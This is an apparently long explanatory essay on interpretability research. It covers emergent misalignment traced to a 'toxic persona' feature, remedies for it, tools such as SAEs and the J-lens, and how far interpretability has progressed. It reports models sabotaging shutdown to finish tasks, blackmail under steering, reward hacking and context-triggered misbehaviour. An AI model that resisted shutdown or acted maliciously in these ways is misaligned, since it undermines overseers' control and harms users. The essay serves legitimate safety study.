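3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
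4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly to work out what it stood for.

The most powerful feature, labelled "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens its imitation of characters who would give such advice, including their other bad behaviour.

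The SAE quickly led the researchers to this surprising hypothesis, and they say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler tools. That fits Nanda's view that SAEs are good for finding unexpected explanations, while steering vectors and probes work better once researchers know which concept they want. However, after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its chain of thought. A careful reader might have thought of personas from this text without an SAE, but would have had no feature to add or subtract to test the idea.

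The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions. The score rose above zero only in mixtures with more bad data, such as 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who saw this early warning could clean the data before the model misbehaved. But 44 questions could easily miss a rare behaviour, so a larger behavioural test would make the comparison more convincing.

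The researchers describe their problem as fairly easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training that had one obvious effect. They also tried ranking the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise their importance.

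### Whether the explanation is right

The persona explanation also applies to models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

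A feature that differs between a misaligned model and its original might be a by-product of the change rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists. It also compares the effects of intervening on these directions and on matched random directions, which is a stricter test than steering alone.

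*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a serious rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct rather than just moving the assistant towards a villain. Steering experiments can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because adding a villainous direction should produce villainous answers under both. The paper proposes a better test, which is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers for a range of personas. If the assistant still became villainous while the other characters stayed distinct, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

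Forgotten safety training can't be the main cause of the misalignment in the OpenAI researchers' experiment. They tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The persona account is also incomplete, because no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did cause errors.

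All this evidence comes from deliberate training on mostly artificial data. When OpenAI's researchers used ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A natural flaw might also be harder to trace, since the planted quirks that Szablewski and colleagues studied varied so much in readability.

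Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that most insights into today's models won't be directly useful for future ones, but argues that these insights are mainly valuable for showing which methods work. On this view, the persona research would remain useful even if later models had no toxic persona feature, because it shows that comparing features before and after training can reveal an unexpected cause.

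### Whether anyone needed the explanation to fix the problem

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found a remedy that requires no access to activations. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%.

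Other researchers have used internal findings to prevent the problem during training. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in work with Anthropic in 2025, need only a description of a trait in words, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. To make a vector for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions with an evil system prompt and with a helpful one. They keep the questions on which both prompts worked, average the activations over each answer at a chosen layer, and subtract:

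e = (average activation in evil answers) − (average activation in helpful answers)

Developers can then steer the model away from evil while it is in use. In preventive steering, they instead add a multiple of e to the activations during fine-tuning. The vector supplies the evil that would help the model fit the bad data, so the weights need to change less to produce it. After training, they stop adding the vector.

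Concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so the model can't rely on that concept to fit the data. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed it in a project the Google DeepMind team supervised, after several other ideas had failed. They wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites evidence that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But CAFT required an SAE for each model and people to interpret the SAE's features, and nobody had shown that it works across the wider range of models in that paper.

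Inoculation prompting achieves a similar effect with a prompt. The developer adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removes it after training. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this one prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment in several settings. The rate fell from about 20% to about 3% on GPT-4.1-mini, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, note that changing a prompt is easier than steering a model during training. They also credit Betley and colleagues with demonstrating the idea earlier, so this remedy did not depend on discovering persona features.

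*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares several remedies on models fine-tuned with insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. It also tests whether a model can still learn harmless tasks and the narrow behaviour in the training data.

| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
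|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Preventive steering with a persona vector | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Inoculation prompting | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Mixing in random ordinary examples | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Mixing in selected ordinary examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Preventive steering worked very well in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning its task at all. Inoculation prompting worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 32-billion-parameter one.

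The most successful method overall used no activations. The researchers scored each ordinary example by how much harder its answer was to predict for deliberately misaligned models than for the aligned one:

s = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

L₀ is the aligned model's average prediction error per token of the answer, L₁ is the same error averaged over the misaligned models, and ε is a constant that stops answers with unusually low errors from dominating. The researchers removed refusals, which had made the models less coherent, and mixed the highest-scoring examples into the training data. Emergent misalignment is therefore a case where an internal explanation was informative but developers did not need it. Google DeepMind itself calls better data an extremely strong baseline. It expects internal methods to be most useful for problems that better data can't easily fix, such as models that behave well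 only in training.

### Internal findings that changed training

An internal finding can also show a developer which data to repair. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions which suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the message's mention of vodka to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the model represented the language well before writing any of it. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English and left the reply in the original language. These examples are much better evidence than the descriptions alone, though Karvonen and colleagues showed that Claude could often guess this kind of cause without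 an NLA.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies the approach more systematically to preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers use interpretability tools to find concepts that may distinguish the preferred answers. People then decide which of these concepts the model should learn, and the researchers change the data or the reward to match. They report that this exposed unwanted signals in existing data and reduced what models learned from them. In this process, internal findings change training decisions, and people can reject a bad hypothesis before it affects the model.

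Some training methods use internal signals more directly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes work by Newman and colleagues, who reduced hallucinations by training a model further on those of its own answers that agreed with its internal signals of truthfulness. But selecting data this way means training on the output of an internal check, so Amodei's warning about the check losing its independence applies. Finding and deleting a batch of badly translated examples carries less of this risk.

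### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained a model's behaviour in one of its investigations without using white-box tools. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar test. Gemini fetched the problems one at a time with a command and had to submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next one would shut the machine down, which would stop it from submitting anything.

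The researchers counted Gemini as complying only if it immediately made the next request, which it did in 7% of 1,000 runs. When they told it in advance that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, the figure rose to 84%. They read its chain of thought in the runs where it hadn't complied and found that it always mentioned finishing its task or saving its progress. So they rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the new instructions, in 500 runs each. All three models always complied if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

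The low starting figure exaggerates the resistance because it includes runs in which Gemini only looked around or tried to submit its answers early. The new prompt also told Gemini to keep using the command, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept the shutdown. The results are still strong evidence against a robust drive for self-preservation in this test, but weaker evidence about other models. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions.

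A commenter objected that the researchers had explained away the behaviour that mattered. Capable AI may resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, and a model that reasons this way may still obey an explicit order for now. A member of the team replied that a desire to finish one assigned task, combined with instruction-following, fully explains the results. A general tendency to try to stay on might also exist, but the test gives no evidence of it. They disagree mainly about how models will generalise from such reasoning, and neither a clearer prompt nor a single internal measurement could settle that.

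In 33% of the failures in the original version, and 89% of those after the advance warning, Gemini wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. An NLA or a probe might show whether it also suspected this when it complied, and so whether it took the threat of replacement seriously. The researchers didn't need this information to show that the instructions were ambiguous.

### Two ways to validate an explanation

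The DeepMind team concludes from cases like this that researchers should try simple methods first, and should test an explanation with a prediction that isn't stated purely in interpretability concepts. For example, a researcher might report that an SAE feature affects the model and seems to represent evaluation awareness. The team would find it more convincing if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increased blackmail, because people can observe that behaviour without trusting the feature's label.

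The persona explanation meets this standard because steering changed how often models gave malicious answers. However, an explanation can meet the standard and still be wrong. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a steering vector might change behaviour for some unintended reason, the same doubt already raised about Sonnet 4.5. Successful predictions therefore need controls, such as matched random directions, and ideally a further successful prediction that contradicts the rival explanation.

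Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly at the end of a project. According to the DeepMind team, the five people on Lindsey's team start with an interesting question, try features, probes, steering and whatever else seems useful, and look for a practical test once they think they understand what is happening. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Several vectors stopped the model from writing that it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A team that had chosen "fewer mentions of testing" as its score could have stopped there and missed the more important effect. Choosing "more misbehaviour" would have been worse, because the researchers would have been searching for the result they were supposed to measure.

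Another project connected with Lindsey's team began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a main direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character. They asked only afterward whether keeping the model's activations high along this direction would make jailbreaks harder without reducing its abilities. DeepMind's team aims to drop a line of research after about two weeks without signs of progress, so it might have stopped this project early. Its members think Lindsey's good judgment and early access to new models justify this approach, but they doubt it would suit most other researchers.

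Researchers who explore openly, trying many features and vectors, are also likely to find some that seem to work by chance, so they should run the final test on prompts they didn't use in the search. DeepMind's rule doesn't remove this problem, because it lets researchers choose their test after they have found something interesting.

### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by tasks at all. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should work this way, though its members disagree about how many. But they think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it.

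In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that researchers should aim to understand neural networks fully. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He compares quick fixes to changing a broken program's settings until it works again, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

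That reply is a good objection to using interpretability for assurance, but alignment science can benefit from understanding that is far from complete. DeepMind's standard also allows for this kind of work, because a task can be as simple as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The risk is greater when researchers compare methods only by how much they improve a safety score, since a method can improve the score without anyone learning why.

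Inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in one set of reinforcement learning experiments, and the researchers recommended it for production training. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies can leave a model that misbehaves only in particular contexts. When evaluators used the inoculation prompt itself, the unwanted behaviour could be stronger than in a model trained without the prompt. The study did not test preventive steering, so it does not show whether that internal remedy has the same defect.

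Gao worries about this kind of failure, although researchers found it by testing behaviour in more contexts rather than by explaining the model's computations. Adding those contexts to the safety score would catch the same failure next time, but not failures whose triggers nobody had thought to test. Researchers could use an explanation of what the model had learned to decide where to look for those.

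## What the progress from toy models to production models shows

Many defenders of interpretability admit that today's tools are weak, but say they are improving quickly. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In about four years, interpretability methods have moved from toy networks to the models that companies release.
2. This progress will continue.
3. The failures of present methods are therefore weak evidence about how much interpretability will help in future.

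Amodei pointed to this kind of progress in April 2025, when he wrote that only a year earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it.

Interpretability methods can improve in scale, fidelity, or usefulness. They improve in scale if they work on larger models, and in fidelity if they capture more of what a model computes or capture it more accurately. They improve in usefulness if people do a safety task better with them than without them. A method can improve in one of these ways and not in the others, so the argument from progress depends on which have improved.

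### Five features in two dimensions

By 2020, researchers had found neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to things such as cars and wheels. They could even see that the car neuron responded to wheels underneath the car. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons responded to unrelated words and ideas. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show how superposition could cause this.

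One of their networks had to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. If x is the list of the five features' values, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W gives each feature a direction in a plane, so h is a point in that plane. To recover a feature, the network computes how far h lies along the feature's direction and adds a constant from b. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

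A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When they were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners are 72° apart. If only the first feature is active, at full strength, h scores 1 along the first direction, 0.31 along each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the other two. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from every score, only the first feature's score stays positive, and the network can scale it back up to 1.

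The trick fails if the first and third features are active together. The sum of their directions points exactly along the second direction, so the network outputs the second feature, which is absent, instead of the two that are present. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The network can tolerate it because two or more features are active on only about 2% of inputs.

The experiment showed why looking for directions might work better than studying single neurons. The researchers had invented the features themselves, so they could check whether the network had stored them, which was a great advantage over later work. They warned that it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

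### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for such directions in a real language model, though a tiny one with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activations. An SAE approximates each activation x as a sum of features:

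x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features. The researchers trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that a typical feature was interpretable and that the features explained a non-trivial part of what the layer did.

Bricken and colleagues could not say how good this decomposition was. Engineers can usually use a network's error on new data to tell whether it is learning, but Bricken and colleagues looked for a comparable score for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory. They also left open whether the model was built from these features or the features were only a convenient description of it.

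By 2024 the method worked on a commercial model. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used an AI system to help label features. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, the 30 million features cover at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

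### Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, also lists planning in poetry and multilingual circuits among the findings from Haiku.

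Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and the share may be lower for the long transcripts that auditors often have to explain.

Each map also describes only one prompt. In 2025 Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand. A map of the whole model would be far more useful for predicting what it will do on new prompts, but *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that superposition makes one hard to build. Features that share neurons also share weights, so some of the apparent connections between features are only by-products of that sharing. The researchers had turned to single prompts mainly to avoid this interference. It was still a central obstacle three years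 after the pentagon experiment, even though the models were much larger.

### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that looks for concepts a model could put into words. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian.
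2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts. This picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one context.
3. They multiply a new activation by the averaged table and apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

In symbols, with h for the activations and W_U for the weights of the output step:

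J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Norm rescales the activations and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. This works fairly well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens showed "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby".

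The researchers also split the model's representation of each concept into the part that J-lens directions could describe and the rest. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, at the same strength, did so in 5%. They concluded that the model has a small workspace of concepts that many of its circuits can use, while most of its processing happens elsewhere. They compared this to the global workspace theory of human consciousness, but took no position on whether models have experiences.

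The J-lens leaves a lot unexplained. The workspace never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. The basic method can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" but doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and lists from the first third of the model are mostly noise. Nobody yet knows how a concept gets into the workspace.

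The most serious gap for safety is that the model can do well-practised tasks without using the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour reinforced enough in training might also bypass it. They consider the J-lens useful for finding transcripts that deserve review, but do not claim that monitoring the workspace would be sufficient.

### An outside test of the J-lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. Nanda, whose review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it.

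Nanda's own attempt to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, had mixed results. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thought might be due to his team's mistakes or the weaker model. On questions that required two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This gives little support to the idea that the J-lens had found a separate intermediate step, though the questions may have been too easy to test this.

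Nanda was more doubtful about experiments in which the model behaved worse after researchers removed words such as "fake" from the workspace. Removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next. The worse behaviour may therefore not be due entirely to a change in the model's unwritten thoughts.

However, the method needs little data or compute. Ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. Nanda's team built a J-lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight GPUs.

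### Progress in scale, fidelity and usefulness

These milestones show progress in scale. In under four years, researchers went from studying five invented features in a toy model to studying the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and NLAs have worked on even newer models. These results disprove any claim made in 2022 that the methods could never run on a commercial model.

Progress in fidelity is much harder to track, because researchers measured something different at each milestone. The 30 million figure is a count of features, while the claim of insight on a quarter of prompts rests on the researchers' own judgement. The J-lens workspace accounts for at most 10% of variation, but that needn't be a failure, since the method looks only for concepts that the model can report. Fidelity has also become harder to establish in one respect, because only the researchers who studied toy networks knew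 the right answers. Researchers can partly make up for this by changing a feature and observing the effect, as in the J-lens swaps, but these experiments can't reveal which features the tool has missed.

The evidence that interpretability is useful for safety is recent and mixed. Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues did not try to improve a safety task, but Anthropic's audits since Sonnet 4.5 show interpretability tools contributing to real decisions. Nanda describes the J-lens, when used by an AI auditor in tests, as moderately better than SAEs and comparable to NLAs in some settings, but much worse at explaining language switching and reward hacking. He wasn't fully confident in the answers the researchers treated as correct, because those answers relied on NLAs.

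SAEs can be hard to use even when they find the right features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, says that using them to study transcripts is still "unwieldy". Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Fellows in an Anthropic research programme tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the SAE.

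In one conversation, a user asked a small Qwen model for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Averaging made the output easier to use but less detailed. A judging model chose the averaged features as the better full description of a message 77% of the time, but when it had to use the features to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one.

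The premise that progress will continue is also less secure than it looks. The milestones came from a series of new methods rather than steady improvement in one. Researchers moved from SAEs to circuit tracing, NLAs and the J-lens, partly because each earlier method left out something important. Expecting more progress therefore means expecting more inventions. The record gives some reason for optimism about that, but we can't use it to predict when the next useful one will arrive or whether it will fix the faults that matter for safety.

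Models have also changed, so interpretability methods could improve every year and still fall further behind. Google DeepMind says most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of thought.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is the best-placed critic of the argument from progress, because it spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. In December 2025, the team said it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering partly because it was disappointed with the progress of such work, both its own and others'.

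The team had hoped SAEs would provide a readable version of any activation. At first they measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations using only a few features. These scores improved, but the researchers didn't know what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be before they could trust the result. They say they learned little about their original question in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

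The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because people could understand what it relied on. This was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were better at revealing things nobody had looked for, such as features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team reduced its work on SAEs because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

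AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, gave similar results. It tests whether a method can detect a chosen concept in text and steer a model towards it. For steering, prompting the model worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept worked best. SAEs were not competitive at either task. This is strong evidence against using SAEs when researchers already know which concept they want, but AxBench doesn't test the discovery of unexpected concepts.

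The team lists several obstacles that larger SAEs would not obviously remove. SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and the team sees no sign of these errors going away. A feature may be spread over several layers. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others may take over its work, which makes the component look less important than it was. And a model that writes thousands of tokens and uses tools carries out a much more complicated process than one that completes a sentence.

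These findings weaken the argument from progress because SAEs grew larger and scored better on their own measure of fidelity without becoming correspondingly useful. Defenders can no longer assume that better scores on a technical measure will lead to better safety work.

But the team's experience doesn't show that new methods will disappoint in the same way. The team credits interpretability with partial progress and calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. Nanda, a self-described pragmatist who leads the team's language model work, said in his 2026 review that he wanted to build a J-lens for audits of Gemini and expected it to be moderately useful. The J-lens came from a study of whether models have something like a human workspace, a question with no direct connection to auditing.

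### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao and other researchers with ambitious goals for interpretability draw a different lesson from the trouble with SAEs. They think ordinary networks may be too tangled to describe accurately after training. If so, researchers could try to train less tangled ones.

Bricken and colleagues had tried this in 2023 and decided it couldn't produce a language model in which every neuron had a single meaning. They forced models to use very few neurons at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explained this with a model that has only one neuron, which is either on or off. It reads four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If it fires for both A and B, the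 model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

fires for A only: ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

fires for A or B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

A lower loss is better, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers. Training sets nearly all of these models' weights to zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. This let the researchers isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

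This is progress in fidelity, because a person can follow such a circuit and check that it does the task on its own. However, the researchers achieved it on small models, which needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Google DeepMind sees no sign that methods for building interpretable models will become efficient enough for the most capable systems. For now, researchers have to give up scale to gain this much fidelity, so the milestones don't show steady progress towards having both.

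Critics also ask what full understanding would mean. If the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably than current methods can, it is hard to distinguish from DeepMind's pragmatic programme. One critic who made this point still supported pursuing most of the ambitious projects, because those projects might be more likely to succeed on future AI systems built very differently. The practical disagreement is smaller than the labels "ambitious" and "pragmatic" suggest. Gao's side thinks simple, accurate explanations of small models will eventually lead to methods for large ones, while DeepMind's team wants evidence along the way that the work helps with a task on current models.

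### Replies to the claim that interpretability cannot work

Some skeptics say that capable networks are too complex for any useful explanation. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped create AxBench, replies that people designed these networks and can observe everything in them, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This is a good reason to keep trying, but biologists have studied some organisms for a century without being able to predict much of their behaviour.

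Potts also argues that analysis sometimes improves models. He cites the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model, and studies of how models represent word order, which helped enable them to read very long texts. He counts the second example as interpretability in a broad sense. These examples show that studying networks can improve them, though the improvements were in ability rather than safety.

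Potts concedes a lot on safety. In August 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody used an analysis of its circuits. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on huge amounts of adversarial testing, while investing in interpretability in case those tests began to fail. Anthropic's published audits, which began soon afterwards, partly address his complaint, but their mixed results are consistent with his priorities.

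A more theoretical defence responds to the worry that a model could hide deception in a form no tool could detect. Its supporters accept that such models are possible in principle, but reply that training produces particular kinds of network, which may be much easier to analyse than the worst case. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, but programmers can prove important facts about many programs that people use.

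Supporters of this view also argue that nobody needs to understand every neuron. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect it only through a few large-scale properties such as strain. If networks are organised similarly, deception might show up among a small number of high-level processes, and checking those would be enough. The J-lens results partly fit this picture, since a small part of the activations had most of the influence on what the model reported. But the warning about well-practised habits is a reason to doubt that every dangerous process would appear at that level.

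People who make this defence argue that interpretability could plausibly succeed in several ways, so nobody can dismiss the whole field with a general argument. They don't claim that things will probably turn out so well. Their argument works, but it gives developers no reason to trust the tools they have now.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei gave two timelines for interpretability that people sometimes confuse. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that his "MRI for AI" would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced systems within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035.

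Published evidence as of October 2026 does not suggest that Anthropic is close to its 2027 goal. In the company's own auditing game, the investigator usually failed without the training data, even with NLAs. Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 also often gave conflicting results. In July 2026 Nanda wrote that he didn't expect the J-lens to reliably flag everything important, and that basically no existing interpretability technique would. Flagging everything important is a higher standard than the goal's "most problems", so his remark alone doesn't show that the goal is out of reach.

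Anthropic has made substantial progress in interpretability. It has regularly used interpretability to examine its models since the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, but these examinations could still miss a large share of the problems in them.

It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal, because nobody knows how many problems a commercial model has, and detection rates for planted flaws are a poor substitute. Amodei did not specify which problems count or what detection rate would count as reliable, so Anthropic could declare success on a narrow set of known problems while its tools still missed unfamiliar ones.

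Steady progress in interpretability may also be too slow. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, several years before the earliest date in his bet on an MRI for AI. He concluded that interpretability was in a race with AI development, and he supported export controls partly because a lead over China might let the United States slow down while the tools caught up. If his dates are right, developers would need interpretability to speed up, AI to slow down, or other safeguards in the meantime.

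## The open disagreements and the experiments that would settle them

Part of the dispute over interpretability is conceptual, because people can judge the same results by different standards. For example, they could disagree this way about whether Anthropic has met Amodei's goal for 2027. The rest is empirical, and experiments could settle much of it if both sides first agreed on the standards.

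### Standards to agree on before the experiments

People disagree about what counts as success, partly because assurance requires a much lower miss rate than alignment science does. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers should judge a proxy task (a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones) by asking whether succeeding at it would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal. Skeptics should answer the same question. Someone who thinks only a guarantee of safety is worth having won't change their mind because a tool helped in an audit, however large the improvement.

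The fair baseline for an interpretability tool depends on what the investigator could do without it. A developer's own staff can read a model's whole chain of thought, but outsiders often can't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought for only two of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received only summaries of the reasoning in some tests, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An interpretability tool might therefore add a lot for an outside auditor and very little for the developer, so measuring its value to one doesn't establish its value to the other.

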